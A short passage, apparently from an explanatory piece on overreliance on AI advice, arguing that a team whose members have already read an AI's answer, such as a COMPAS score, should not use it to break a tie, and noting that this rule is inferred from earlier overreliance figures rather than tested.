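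Finally, a team that has already read the AI's answer shouldn't use it to break a tie. If two colleagues decide independently and only then look at the AI's answer, using it to settle a disagreement gives the same result as the confirmation tree. But if both read it beforehand, it counts twice, first by shaping their opinions and then as the deciding vote. That is how pairs in the earlier calculation reached 78% overreliance, compared with 53% for someone alone.

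This rule is inferred from that arithmetic and from the groups that used COMPAS as a tiebreaker, not from an experiment that compared tiebreakers. Following it can also reduce accuracy if the AI is much better at the task than anyone on the team. Otherwise, a colleague who hasn't seen the AI's answer would be a better tiebreaker, and a document that settles the question would be better still. If the team has neither and must decide anyway, it can record that its members disagreed and that the AI's answer broke the tie.
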